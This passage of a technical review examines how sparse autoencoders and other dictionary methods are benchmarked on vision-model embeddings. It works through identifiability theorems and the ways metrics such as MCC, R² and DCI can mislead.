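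The balance between these two errors also depends on sparsity. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) simulated a large set of embeddings with known features and activations. They found that the number of active units controlled a trade-off between precision (the share of a unit's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of a feature's appearances that the unit detects). Comparing two SAEs at a single sparsity can therefore favour the one better suited to that setting, whether the comparison uses F1 or accuracy.

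### Help from the labels

The formula uses the list of objects to choose a unit and a threshold for each object. The search covers at most 20 units and 100 thresholds, so it can hardly find high scores by luck, which is when using the list would matter most. With the threshold at the 99th percentile, a unit fires on 20 of 2,000 collages. To improve on guessing that the object is always absent, at least 11 of these 20 must contain it, when chance would put it in four. A unit unrelated to the object would reach 11 about once in 1,800 tries, and the gain would be around 0.001.

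The labels also help by supplying a threshold that nobody would know on natural images. Suppose a unit has an activation of 0.9 on collages with a ruby and 0.3 on collages with any other red gem. With a threshold of 0.5, it detects rubies perfectly and scores 1. A user who looked at every image where the unit is active would also see garnets, and would probably call the unit "red gem".

The choice of thresholds may also disadvantage some older methods, such as PCA and ICA, which can produce negative activations and whose components have arbitrary signs. The formula counts an object as present only when the activation is above the threshold, so a component that is strongly negative for rubies gets no credit for detecting them. An ICA that isolated all 20 objects but had half the signs reversed would score 0.90. Fel and colleagues do not mention correcting the signs, though testing each component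 in both directions would be a simple way to do it. SAEs don't have this problem because their activations are never negative.

Fixing the number of atoms at the true number of objects is more defensible. Because the formula picks the best atom, adding atoms to a dictionary can raise its score but never lower it, so without a common size a method could score higher just by having more atoms. But fixing the number means the benchmark doesn't test whether a method would split ruby among several atoms, or merge it with another gem, when the number of gems is unknown.

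### Activations without atoms

The accuracy formula does not include the dictionary D, so a method could detect every ruby and still have the wrong vector for "ruby".

In a simple model, a collage's embedding is the average of four object vectors, drawn from 20 that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Without mean subtraction, the average of all the ruby collages is about 35 degrees away from the ruby vector, because the other 19 gems contribute to it. An SAE could use this average as its atom and still score 1 for ruby if its encoder, which has its own weights, detected rubies perfectly. A researcher who added the atom to an embedding to make the vision model detect a ruby would also be adding a little of every other gem.

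Correct atoms do not guarantee correct activations, because a dictionary can leave the activations undetermined. Nelson and colleagues therefore measure the two separately when they compare runs. The simulated data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso include the true direction of every feature and the samples in which it is active, so atoms and activations can each be checked against a ground truth. The collages provide the samples in which each feature is active, but not its true direction. One could estimate the missing directions by embedding pictures of each object alone, although a vision model may represent a lone ruby somewhat differently from a ruby among three other gems.

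### Missing points of comparison

"Always absent" is a very weak baseline because it doesn't use the image. Units with random weights would be a fairer comparison. They are untrained, but their outputs depend on the embedding, and some will respond more to rubies than to other gems by chance. Their best scores could be noticeably above the majority-class rate. The published tables don't include such a baseline, so it is unclear whether K-means at 0.814 or PCA at 0.832 on the gems does better than random weights would.

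The tables also lack an upper reference point. A supervised probe, which is a classifier trained on the whole embedding using the labels, would provide one by showing how much information about each object the vision model has kept. On the cocktails, A-SAE scores 0.890 with DINOv2 and 0.974 with ResNet50. A-SAE may handle DINOv2's embeddings badly, or those embeddings may not distinguish the cocktails well enough for any method to score higher. If a probe also scored about 0.89 on DINOv2, the second explanation would be more likely.

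*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a set of tests with some of these safeguards. It uses simulated features, and each of its 92 tasks is to determine whether one feature, or a combination of two or three, is active. The target for each test set is 1,500 positive and 1,500 negative examples, so always answering "absent" would score 50%. Some tasks are negative controls, which test for features outside the SAE's coverage. A high score on these must come from something other than a unit for the feature.

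### Explanations for the archetypal lead

None of these weaknesses obviously favours the archetypal SAEs over the ordinary ones. Both kinds have non-negative activations, the same number of atoms and the same majority-class rate. The gap of 0.11 on the gems is also far too large to come from a lucky choice of threshold. It has at least three possible explanations.

Fel and colleagues attribute the lead to each atom matching an actual concept. If so, the lead should hold on other images, where objects vary in size and some appear together much more often than others.

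Alternatively, the constraint may happen to suit collages. When embeddings are centred and objects are mixed evenly, the average of the collages containing a ruby points in the ruby's direction, so a method that builds atoms from averages can easily find it. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) give general support for this explanation in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*, where they show that an SAE's internal assumptions bias it toward detecting only some of the concepts in a model's activations. Fel is a co-author of that paper, and Lubana is a co-author of both. If this explanation is right, the score is accurate for collages, because the archetypal units do detect the objects in them, but it would not predict success on photographs, where dogs and leashes do not mix evenly with everything else.

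The lead could also come from unequal treatment of the methods. The blog post's statement that standard and archetypal SAEs trained "under identical conditions" refers to the large runs on hundreds of millions of tokens, not to the collages, for which Fel and colleagues give no tuning details. Even identical conditions can favour one method, since a learning rate or sparsity that suits it may hold another back. An ordinary SAE also starts with random atoms instead of cluster centres, and has only 2,000 collages from which to learn better ones.

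There is particular reason to suspect the starting point, because Brzozowski and Chung found that it strongly affected agreement between runs on DINOv2. Using patch embeddings from pictures of rabbits, they measured the average cosine distance between matched atoms, where lower means closer agreement. The distance was 0.433 for a TopK SAE with random starting atoms and 0.243 for the archetypal SAE. When the TopK SAE started from the same cluster centres as the archetypal SAE, its distance fell to 0.068. It also reconstructed the embeddings slightly better, explaining 57.0% of the variance against the archetypal SAE's 54.2%. The starting point alone therefore improved agreement more than the starting point and the archetypal constraint together. The experiment covered one class of images and did not measure whether units match objects, so it shows only that the starting point can make a large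 difference.

A similar experiment on the collages could separate the explanations. It would train four versions of the same TopK SAE, with and without the archetypal constraint, starting from either random atoms or cluster centres. Each version would get the same number of attempts to tune sparsity and learning rate, using only training collages, and several runs with different seeds. If the unconstrained SAE caught up when started from cluster centres, the starting point would explain the lead. If it caught up from random atoms after proper tuning, the original comparison was probably unequal. A lead that remained only in the two constrained versions would be good evidence that the constraint itself helps.

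That result would still leave open whether the constraint recovers concepts in general or only helps with evenly mixed collages. One could check by training the dictionaries on new collages in which rubies and emeralds appear together nine times out of ten, and testing them on collages that contain exactly one of the two, half with a ruby and half with an emerald. A unit that had learned "ruby" would tell these apart every time, while one that had learned the pair would respond equally to both and be right only half the time. If the archetypal SAEs kept their lead on this test, it would be much more plausible that they recover the true concepts. If they learned the pair, the even mixing would explain much of their scores on the original collages.

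## What theorems say about when recovery is possible

Some identifiability theorems show that many different sets of factors fit the same data equally well, and others give assumptions under which only one set fits.

### The rotation argument

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Disentanglement means learning a representation in which each coordinate follows one factor behind the data, and it is unsupervised when the method sees no labels for those factors.

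A small example shows why. Suppose a program draws discs. It picks each disc's size s and brightness b independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, both measured relative to a typical disc. Now define two new factors:

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (b − s)/√2

This turns the axes by 45 degrees. A round cloud of normally distributed points looks the same from every angle, so u and v are also independent and normally distributed. A second program could pick u and v first, compute s = (u − v)/√2 and b = (u + v)/√2, and draw the disc. Both programs produce the same images equally often, so a method that uses only the images cannot distinguish them. If its units follow s and b, it has recovered the variables the first program picks but not those the second picks, because increasing the disc's size s by 1 raises u by 0.71 and lowers v by 0.71.

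The theorem covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density, whatever their distributions. One can stretch each factor until it is normally distributed, rotate the stretched factors, and then undo the stretching. A change in any one of the old factors then changes all of the new ones (Locatello, 2021, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*).

Disentanglement may still be possible in practice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The method needs built-in preferences that lead it to particular solutions, and the data must have matching structure for those solutions to be correct.

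A benchmark score therefore depends on the labels as well as the method. If the disc dataset's labels had been u and v instead of s and b, the same method would have failed on the same images. Fel and colleagues infer from a high score that a method has the right inductive biases. This inference is fair for the collages, but it extends to natural photographs only if the concepts in them have the same kind of structure.

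Locatello and colleagues also found in their experiments that they seemingly could not pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. This matters for tuning because a researcher can use a benchmark's labels to choose the best sparsity or learning rate, but natural photographs have no such labels. A method tuned with labels may therefore do worse on photographs, even if its assumptions suit them.

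The theorem does not strictly apply to the collages. An object is either present or absent, so its presence has no smooth density, and because each collage has exactly four objects, the presence of one makes the others less likely. Sparsity also weakens the rotation argument. A disc with s = 1 and b = 0 has one active factor, but after the rotation it has two, u = 0.71 and v = −0.71. If the true factors are usually zero, a method that favors solutions with few active units can reject the rotated ones. Dictionary methods rely on this sparsity, and the positive theorems state how much of it recovery requires and what else must hold.

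### Sparsity, coherence and varied combinations

The simplest case is one where the dictionary is already known and only the activations are missing. The coherence μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two of its atoms. If an embedding is an exact sum of s atoms, and

s < ½(1 + 1/μ)

then no other combination of s or fewer atoms gives the same embedding. Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, use a version of this bound for signals built from small patterns that can appear in many places. In their version, s counts only the activations close enough to overlap.

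| Largest cosine μ | ½(1 + 1/μ) | Active atoms guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.125 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 5 |

The atoms for dog, ball and grass have a coherence of 0.8, because grass and ball point in similar directions. The bound therefore guarantees a unique description only for images that need one atom, such as the empty lawn. The dog on the lawn needs two atoms and has a second description. The bound guarantees uniqueness for four active atoms only if the coherence is below 1/7, or about 0.14.

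Large dictionaries cannot meet this standard at the sparsity levels people use. Nelson and colleagues train SAEs with 4,096 atoms on 768-dimensional embeddings and allow 40 active atoms. If the atoms pointed in random directions, the closest pair would have a cosine of about 0.19, which would guarantee uniqueness for only three active atoms. No arrangement of 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions has a coherence below 0.0325, so the guarantee can cover at most 15 active atoms.

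The bound is strict because it covers the worst possible combination of atoms, and most combinations are much easier to recover. Klindt and colleagues quote a result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements. Under this result, recovery is very likely if the number of dimensions exceeds roughly K log(N/K), where K is the number of active features and N the total number. With 40 active features out of 4,096, that is about 185 dimensions, far fewer than 768. The estimate is rough because it leaves out a constant factor.

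None of this is a problem for the collages, because their few object vectors are almost certainly linearly independent, even if two gems have a cosine of 0.5. A method can therefore score well on the collages without being tested on the crowding that makes natural-image dictionaries ambiguous.

Learning the atoms as well is harder. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) and Hillar and Sommer (2015) are the usual references for conditions under which the data determine both the atoms and the activations. Besides sparse activations and sufficiently distinct atoms, these conditions require data with varied combinations of atoms.

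Suppose each image contains two gems in varying amounts. The embeddings of images with a ruby and an emerald lie in one plane, and those with a ruby and a topaz lie in another. The two planes meet in a line, which is the ruby direction. If rubies only appeared with emeralds, there would be no second plane, and we couldn't tell which direction in the first plane was the ruby direction.

The amounts of each concept must vary too. In the earlier drawings of red and green circles and squares, *red* appears with both shapes, *circle* appears with both colours, and the four atoms are at right angles. Yet a dictionary of pairs such as *red circle* fits the drawings just as well, because every drawing contains exactly one unit of colour and one of shape. The pair dictionary fails if we add a drawing with two units of red and one of circle. Each pair atom contains colour and shape in equal amounts,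 so no sum of them can contain twice as much colour as shape.

Collages are closer to the fixed drawings. Even a set of nine objects gives enough combinations, since two collages that share only the ruby involve seven objects and two that share nothing involve eight. But an object is either in a collage or not, so if it always adds the same vector to the embedding, its amount never varies. Theorems that require varying amounts then give no guarantee for collages, although the true atoms could still be unique for other reasons.

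Even if only one dictionary fits, training may not find it. Tolooshams and colleagues simulated signals from known patterns, and the error in their SAE's learned patterns fell towards zero. They also tested starting points further from the true patterns. When the patterns were smooth, a conventional convolutional SAE did worse from these starting points than their own design. To their knowledge, no existing sparse-coding theory guarantees recovery from a random start. This is another reason to suspect that starting from cluster centres helped the archetypal SAEs on the collages.

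### Conditions for two SAEs to agree

Nelson and colleagues adapt the classical conditions to SAEs. They ask when two SAEs that train separately on the same data will end up with nearly the same atoms and activations, apart from order and sign. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- The SAEs reconstruct the data accurately.
- The data cover the space of embeddings densely enough.
- Atoms that occur together are sufficiently distinct.
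- Atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations.

They measure distinctness with a number δ. For a code z that uses only the atoms in question, it must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖zD‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

δ is 0 if the atoms are at right angles and 0.8 for two atoms with a cosine of 0.8. The classical theory applies this test to every possible combination of active atoms, which is far too many to check. Nelson and colleagues apply it only to the combined set of atoms used by each pair of actual inputs, so their guarantee holds for the data distribution on which the SAE was trained and may not hold elsewhere.

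After the paper was accepted, they began translating the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics, and found that one assumption was too weak. The corrected version requires that, for each combination of active atoms, the activations spread over a region with positive volume. This states precisely the requirement that amounts vary, which collages with fixed object vectors would violate.

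The accuracy condition is also very strict. For embeddings of length 1 and 40 active units, the formula in the proof requires every reconstruction error to have length below 0.01, even when all other quantities are as favourable as possible. On DINOv2, the lowest average squared error that Nelson and colleagues report is 0.191, which corresponds to an error length of about 0.44. The theorem therefore shows which properties should help recovery, but it does not guarantee that SAEs trained on vision models recover the true concepts.

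iSAE changes the TopK SAE in two ways to bring it closer to these conditions. It uses AbsTopK, which keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so one atom can represent both a direction and its opposite. It also adds a penalty that pushes atoms that are active together towards right angles. iSAE-ME makes both changes and adds a multi-step encoder, which refines the activations five times instead of computing them in one pass.

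They tested these versions on DINOv2's patch embeddings of ImageNet photographs. In the table, atom agreement is the average absolute cosine similarity between matched atoms from two runs. Activation overlap is the number of units active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| Model | Squared error | Atom agreement | Activation overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 |
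| AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 |
| iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The gains are modest. An overlap of 0.519 means that about 27 of the 40 active units match across runs, and iSAE raises this to about 30. The multi-step encoder gives the lowest error but the worst agreement, with about 21 matching units, even though it made the runs agree almost perfectly on simulated data. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training on real embeddings gets stuck in different solutions from run to run.

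Nelson and colleagues state that their theorem does not establish recovery of the true concepts. Their results on the language model Pythia-160m show that agreement can increase without better recovery. iSAE raised activation overlap from 0.398 to 0.526, but its accuracy at detecting concepts chosen in advance was 0.907, compared with 0.909 for plain TopK.

### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong atoms

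Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that an SAE can reduce its reconstruction loss to zero without recovering any true feature. They assume that embeddings are sums of sparse, non-negative features, so the SAE can fail even when this description of the vision model's embeddings is correct.

For example, suppose the two true features have the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). An SAE with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) can copy each coordinate of the embedding into its own unit. It reconstructs every embedding exactly, but both units respond to both features and neither atom matches a feature. Allowing only one active unit at a time would rule out this solution when the features occur separately. In general, having more atoms than features allows more wrong solutions, because there are then more unknowns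 than equations.

The proof uses a simplified loss that counts each feature only when it occurs alone. This is a good approximation when features are extremely rare, and the proof requires each of n features to be active in at most a fraction 1/n of the inputs. In the benchmark, each of c objects appears in a fraction 4/c of the collages, four times the limit, and never appears alone. The benchmark also has exactly as many atoms as objects. So the theorem does not show that the collages have false solutions with perfect reconstruction.

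It also describes what the loss permits, not what training usually finds. On the Linear Representation Bench, a simulated test that Tang and colleagues built, a TopK SAE recovered about 85% of the true features.

They also prove that training can get stuck at solutions where one unit responds to several features. This theorem seems closer to what happens on the collages. In their example with two features and two units, the first unit responds to both features and reconstructs each as an equal blend of the two, while the second unit never fires. The loss is well above zero, but a small change to only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce it. Fel and colleagues report that standard SAEs often fuse objects on the collages, and this could be because training got stuck in the same way. If so, the low scores would reflect how training went, and a better starting point might be enough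 to raise them.

Tang and colleagues also show how overlapping categories produce irregular units. A unit for dogs may respond to every breed except border collies, because border collies have their own unit. A benchmark with the label "dog" would count this as an error, although the two units together cover the category.

Their remedy is to tie some atoms to known directions during training. On CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, they used the average embedding of each class as a stand-in for its true direction and tied 30 units to these averages. For a TopK SAE, the average best match between the learned units and the class averages rose from 0.517 to 0.851. This large gain shows only that the units became more like class averages. A benchmark that uses averages as its ground truth favours methods that build their atoms from averages, as archetypal SAEs do.

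### Assumptions in the encoder

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain how the concepts an SAE can detect depend on the shape of the region where each unit is active. A ReLU or JumpReLU unit is active when a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates exceeds a threshold, so its region is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Such a unit can match a concept perfectly only if a flat boundary separates the embeddings that contain the concept from those that do not.

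In a TopK SAE, a unit fires only if it is among the K strongest, so the region of inputs where it fires also depends on the other units. These regions are more flexible, but concepts must differ in angle. TopK also gives every input the same number of active units, which suits concepts that all need the same number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on simulated clusters of points, with each cluster representing a concept. In two dimensions, ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most about 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. In another test, the clusters occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK accounted for 80% of a cluster's variance only when K exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions, so no small K worked for every cluster.

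Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which activates units according to the embedding's distance from learned reference points and lets the number of active units vary. On DINOv2's embeddings of ten ImageNet classes, SpaDE's best units matched the classes more closely than those of the other SAEs and reached an F1 score of 1 on four classes, including French horns and gas pumps. This supports their view that the assumptions matter on real embeddings too. But each image in that test belonged to one class, and they say they studied only concepts that exclude one another, whereas collages always contain four concepts at once.

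These assumptions do not obviously explain the collage results. If each object adds its own vector and the vectors are linearly independent, a flat boundary can separate the collages with a ruby from those without one. A vanilla SAE, which uses ReLU, could then score 1, but its average score is only about 0.8. Either the embeddings do not follow this simple model, or the SAE did not find a solution that its encoder allows. The encoder also does not explain why the archetypal SAE scores higher than the TopK SAE. RA-SAE uses a TopK encoder and constrains only the dictionary, so in this analysis the same assumption about where concepts lie applies to both.

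### From factors in the image to directions in the embedding

All the theorems about sparse dictionaries start from the embedding, which they assume is a sum of atoms, whereas the benchmark's labels describe the image. The vision model that turns images into embeddings wasn't trained to keep the labeled factors apart. If it gives two potions the same embedding, no dictionary method can distinguish them, and a low score would be due to the vision model.

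A dictionary method can also get a low score when it recovers exactly what the vision model encodes, if the benchmark's labels describe a different property. Suppose the model has separate directions for a ruby in each of four positions. A unit that perfectly detects "ruby at top left" would fire in only a quarter of the collages with a ruby. With 20 gems, its accuracy for "ruby" would be 0.85, barely better than always answering "absent".

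Comparing methods on the collages helps to separate these causes, because every method received the same embeddings. The archetypal SAEs averaged at least 0.94, so the embeddings must contain information about most objects in a form that single units can use. The vision models therefore cannot be the main reason the other methods averaged 0.85 or less, though they may account for part of the gap between the archetypal SAEs' scores and 1.

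Klindt and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect that image factors become directions in the embedding. They write g for the process that turns factors into an image and f for the vision model that turns the image into an embedding. Both are highly nonlinear. They cite a theorem by Reizinger and colleagues (2024) that, for certain classifiers, the combination of the two is linear:

f(g(z)) = Lz

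Here z is the list of factors and L is a fixed matrix. Each column of L is the direction for one factor, so the embedding is a sum of such directions, as dictionary methods require. The classifier does not identify the individual factors, because L is unknown and may mix them. Klindt and colleagues propose then separating them with sparse coding.

The theorem makes strong assumptions: that the factors lie on a sphere and form clusters, that the embedding has as many dimensions as there are factors, and that training has reached the lowest possible classification loss. Klindt and colleagues point out that the assumption about dimensions is a problem for their own argument. People use dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions because they believe that vision models represent more features than they have dimensions, and the theorem does not cover that case.

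The collages meet few of these assumptions. Each collage can be written as a vector with a 1 for each of the four objects present and a 0 for each object absent. These vectors all have Euclidean length 2, so they lie on a sphere, but only at isolated points. The embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the sets have at most 20 objects. DINOv2 learned without class labels and SigLIP learned from captions, so a theorem about classifiers does not cover either. Even for the classifiers, the theorem concerns images from the process that produced their training data, and a classifier trained on ordinary photographs has not been trained on collages of four potions.

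Linearity may still hold approximately, but this has to be measured. Klindt and colleagues' ten examples of adding embeddings support it for pairs of objects. The high archetypal scores are also consistent with it, but they test something weaker, because a unit can detect rubies perfectly even if the embedding contains extra terms for particular pairs, such as a ruby next to an emerald. To test whether the collage embeddings are sums of object vectors, one could fit one vector per object by linear regression and measure how much of the variance in the embeddings of new collages those vectors explain. If they explained nearly all of it, they would also give the benchmark an estimate of the true atoms, which it lacks.

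## How identifiability metrics fail in controlled tests

Identifiability theorems specify which differences from the true factors are harmless, such as order and scale. To check whether a trained method has recovered the factors, researchers need a metric that ignores these differences and responds to all others. They have had reason to doubt their metrics for years. A review, *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), discusses an earlier comparison in which one metric sometimes went down when the others went up. *How Not to Measure Disentanglement* cites evidence that metric scores can disagree with a qualitative study of the same kind of representation. But when two metrics disagree about a trained model, it is hard to tell which is wrong, because nobody knows how well the model actually recovered the factors.

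In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building representations by hand. They draw the factors from a known distribution and compute each unit from them by a fixed rule, such as copying one factor or adding several together. They therefore know the correct result in advance, and a wrong score can only come from the metric.

They concentrate on three metrics: the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), R² and DCI disentanglement. They found 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on recovering hidden factors, of which 25 used MCC, nine used R² and two used DCI. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also uses MCC as one of its ground-truth measures for judging other SAE metrics.

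### Three metrics and what they target

Suppose there are c factors y₁ to y_c and m units with activations z₁ to zₘ. MCC pairs each factor with a different unit, choosing the pairs that give the highest total correlation:

MCC = (1/c) · max over pairings π of Σⱼ |corr(yⱼ, z_π(j))|

The formula assumes at least as many units as factors. When there are fewer units, Joshi and colleagues average over the pairs that exist. MCC is meant to measure recovery up to order, sign and scale, because the formula ignores order and sign and correlation ignores scale. A variant that correlates ranks instead of values also allows each unit to be any consistently increasing or decreasing function of its factor.

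R² measures how well a regression can predict a factor from all the units together:

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σ(yⱼ − ŷⱼ)² / Σ(yⱼ − ȳⱼ)²

Here ŷⱼ is the prediction, ȳⱼ is the factor's mean, and the sums run over the images. The final score is the average over factors. If the regression is linear, R² is 1 whenever the units are an invertible linear mix of the factors, so it measures whether the factors are recovered as a group, not one by one. Joshi and colleagues describe the regression as linear in one place and nonlinear in another. A nonlinear regression would also give high scores to representations that scramble the factors more. *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses MCC to measure recovery of separate factors and R² to measure recovery of the group.

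DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, three scores that Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, introduced together. A model called a probe learns to predict each factor from the units, and wᵢⱼ is the importance of unit i in predicting factor j. Dividing by the unit's total importance gives shares pᵢⱼ that sum to 1. The unit's disentanglement is then

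Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · log(pᵢⱼ) / log(c)

With two factors, a unit scores 1 if it matters for only one, 0.53 if its shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 if it matters equally for both. The overall score averages the unit scores, giving more weight to more important units, and is highest when each unit serves one factor. Completeness measures the reverse, whether each factor depends on a single unit, and informativeness measures the accuracy of the predictions.

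The discs with independent size s and brightness b show how the metrics differ. The turned units are the rotated factors u and v, which are the scaled sum and difference of s and b. The noisy units are s and b plus independent noise with the same variance as the factors.

| Units | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| s and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turned: u and v | 0.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy s and b | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |

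An MCC of 0.71 could therefore mean that each unit mixes two factors, or that each unit tracks the right factor with noise. These problems need different fixes, and the other two scores distinguish between them.

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2023) showed in *DCI-ES* that if there are as many units as factors, the probe is linear, and disentanglement, completeness and informativeness are all 1, the units match the factors up to order and sign (after standardising their scale). They also added a score called explicitness, which is high when a simple probe is enough to predict the factors. If only informativeness and explicitness are 1, and the simplest probe is linear, the units may still be any invertible linear mix of the factors, as with the turned discs.

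The choice of probe affects DCI too. Eastwood and Williams scored models trained on pictures of a teapot that varied in colour and orientation. With lasso, a linear regression that favours few nonzero weights, disentanglement was 0.67 for a variational autoencoder (VAE, a network that compresses images into a few noisy units) and 0.66 for a variant called β-VAE. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the same units scored 0.86 and 0.90, which reversed the models' ranking. Eastwood and Williams also warn that disentanglement and completeness are invalid when the data determine the factors only up to a rotation. This applies to the normally distributed discs, so a method's DCI score on them would depend on chance.

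### Correlated factors

The first property that Joshi and colleagues require is that a metric's score should depend on how the units are built from the factors, and not on how strongly the factors correlate with one another. MCC fails this test. Suppose two factors have the same variance and a correlation of ρ, and the units are y₁ + ½y₂ and ½y₁ + y₂. The correlation between each unit and its closest factor is

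(1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ)

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) of the mixed units is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. The units are equally mixed in both cases, but at ρ = 0.9 the two factors are so similar that a mix of them closely resembles either one. In the simulations, MCC for mixed units also rose with ρ and approached its value for perfect copies of the factors.

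Joshi and colleagues state the result too broadly when they say that MCC goes to 1 for linearly mixed units as ρ approaches either 1 or −1, because the turned discs are an exception. As size and brightness become more strongly correlated, u resembles both of them, but v, which measures their difference, resembles neither. MCC falls from 0.71 at ρ = 0 to 0.60 at ρ = 0.9 and goes to 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. Most mixes don't contain an exact difference like v, so MCC still typically rises as ρ approaches 1. Correlations near −1 are possible only for pairs of factors. If ten factors all have the same correlation with each other, it can't go below −0.11.

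R² passes this test, and Joshi and colleagues recommend it when factors are correlated. But a linear regression can undo any invertible linear mix, so R² is 1 for both mixed units and perfect copies. It therefore can't be used to tell whether a dictionary has a separate unit for each concept. DCI disentanglement does separate the two cases, but in the simulations it dropped almost to zero for even moderate mixing, which made moderately mixed units hard to distinguish from units that had recovered nothing.

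### Missing factors

In the second test, Joshi and colleagues started with ten factors, kept perfect copies of some and dropped the rest. When the factors were independent, dropping any of them lost information, so R² fell in proportion to the number left, as it should. MCC stayed at 1 even when only one factor was left, because it averaged only over the factors that had copies, and those copies were perfect.

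This failure depends on having fewer units than factors, which is rare for SAEs. If a dictionary has 20 units, each of 20 gems can be matched to its own unit, even if some of the units are useless. Suppose ten units match ten of the gems perfectly and the other ten never fire. If the dead units count as zero correlation, MCC is 0.50. But if a researcher discards the dead units before computing MCC, only the ten perfect pairs are left and MCC is 1. Researchers who report MCC should therefore say how many factors they averaged over.

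Joshi and colleagues report in the main text that DCI disentanglement declines in this test as factors disappear, but they prove in the appendix that it stays at 1, because a factor that no unit can predict has almost no importance and drops out of the average.

Both may be right, for different probes. Lasso gives every unit a near-zero weight for a factor it cannot predict, which fits the proof. The random forest importances that Eastwood and Williams use sum to 1 for every factor, even one the forest cannot predict. Suppose five of ten factors are missing, each of the five units perfectly copies one of the remaining factors, and the forest spreads the importance for each missing factor evenly over the units. Each unit then appears to encode six factors, and disentanglement is only 0.35. So when factors are missing, the score can stay high as if nothing were lost, or fall as if the units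 mixed factors.

Dropping a factor loses no information if the remaining factors determine it. Joshi and colleagues tested this by making one factor the cube of another. R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 when the cube was dropped. But when one factor depended jointly on two others, the metrics penalised its removal. The researchers conclude that no current metric detects this kind of redundancy. That is too general, because a linear regression can detect it when the dependence is a simple sum.

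Redundancy can also lower the score of a perfect representation. When one factor is the cube of another, a nonlinear probe can predict either factor from either unit. If the probe divides importance between the two units, DCI disentanglement falls below 1 even though each unit copies exactly one factor. A linear probe does not necessarily divide importance this way.

### More units than factors

The third test is particularly relevant to SAEs because dictionaries for natural images usually have far more atoms than a benchmark has labels. It checks whether the score stays the same when a representation gains units but neither gains nor loses factors. No metric passed for every representation. With 20 factors and 40 units, all three metrics distinguished mixed from unmixed representations. The problems appeared when Joshi and colleagues used five factors and increased the number of units further.

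When units were dense linear mixes of all the factors, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 units per factor to about 0.80 with ten. One likely reason is that a larger set of mixes contains some that are nearly pure by chance. Among 50 random directions in five dimensions, the one closest to a given axis typically has a cosine of about 0.9 with it. A probe can rely mostly on the nearly pure units, so the importance-weighted average mostly reflects them. Selecting these units would also raise MCC.

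MCC was too low for representations that spread each factor over several units. Joshi and colleagues used the sine and cosine of the factor when it had two units, and when it had more, they divided its range into intervals and gave each interval its own unit. The factor was always recoverable from its group of units, but MCC fell from about 0.85 with two units per factor to about 0.65 with ten, because it matches each factor to only one unit. DCI disentanglement stayed near 1 because each unit encoded only one factor.

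SAEs often split concepts in a similar way. Suppose again that the vision model has a separate direction for a ruby in each of four positions, and that a dictionary finds all four. With 20 gems, a unit that fires only for "ruby at top left" has a correlation of 0.46 with the presence of a ruby. If the other gems split in the same way, the dictionary's MCC is 0.46, even though each of its 80 units responds to only one gem and together they detect every gem. This dictionary could count as a success under the definition of Chen and colleagues, which allows a method to split features.

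Joshi and colleagues built a representation with five units, each a nonlinear function of one factor, and then added units that combined several factors nonlinearly. R² collapsed as the number of extra units grew, even though the first five still contained all the information about the factors. All the metrics stayed stable only when the extra units were rescaled copies of single factors.

### Scores for pure noise

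In the last test, the units were random numbers unrelated to the factors, so any score well above zero would be false. R² stayed near zero because Joshi and colleagues tested the regression on samples it had not trained on. DCI disentanglement rose moderately in some settings. MCC rose the most, reaching a reported 0.83 when there were half as many units as samples.

The reason MCC rises is simple. In n samples, two unrelated variables have a correlation that is typically about 1/√n away from zero, in either direction. MCC picks the largest correlations from many candidates, and the largest of m such values is roughly

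√(2 log m / n)

where log is the natural logarithm. From this formula, Joshi and colleagues conclude that the ratio m/n determines the false score, and they advise against trusting MCC when the ratio exceeds about 0.1. But the formula does not depend on the ratio alone. With ten units and 100 samples, the ratio is 0.1 and the formula gives 0.21. With 4,096 units and 400 samples, the ratio is about 10 and the formula gives 0.20. The number of samples matters much more than the number of units, which enters only through its logarithm.

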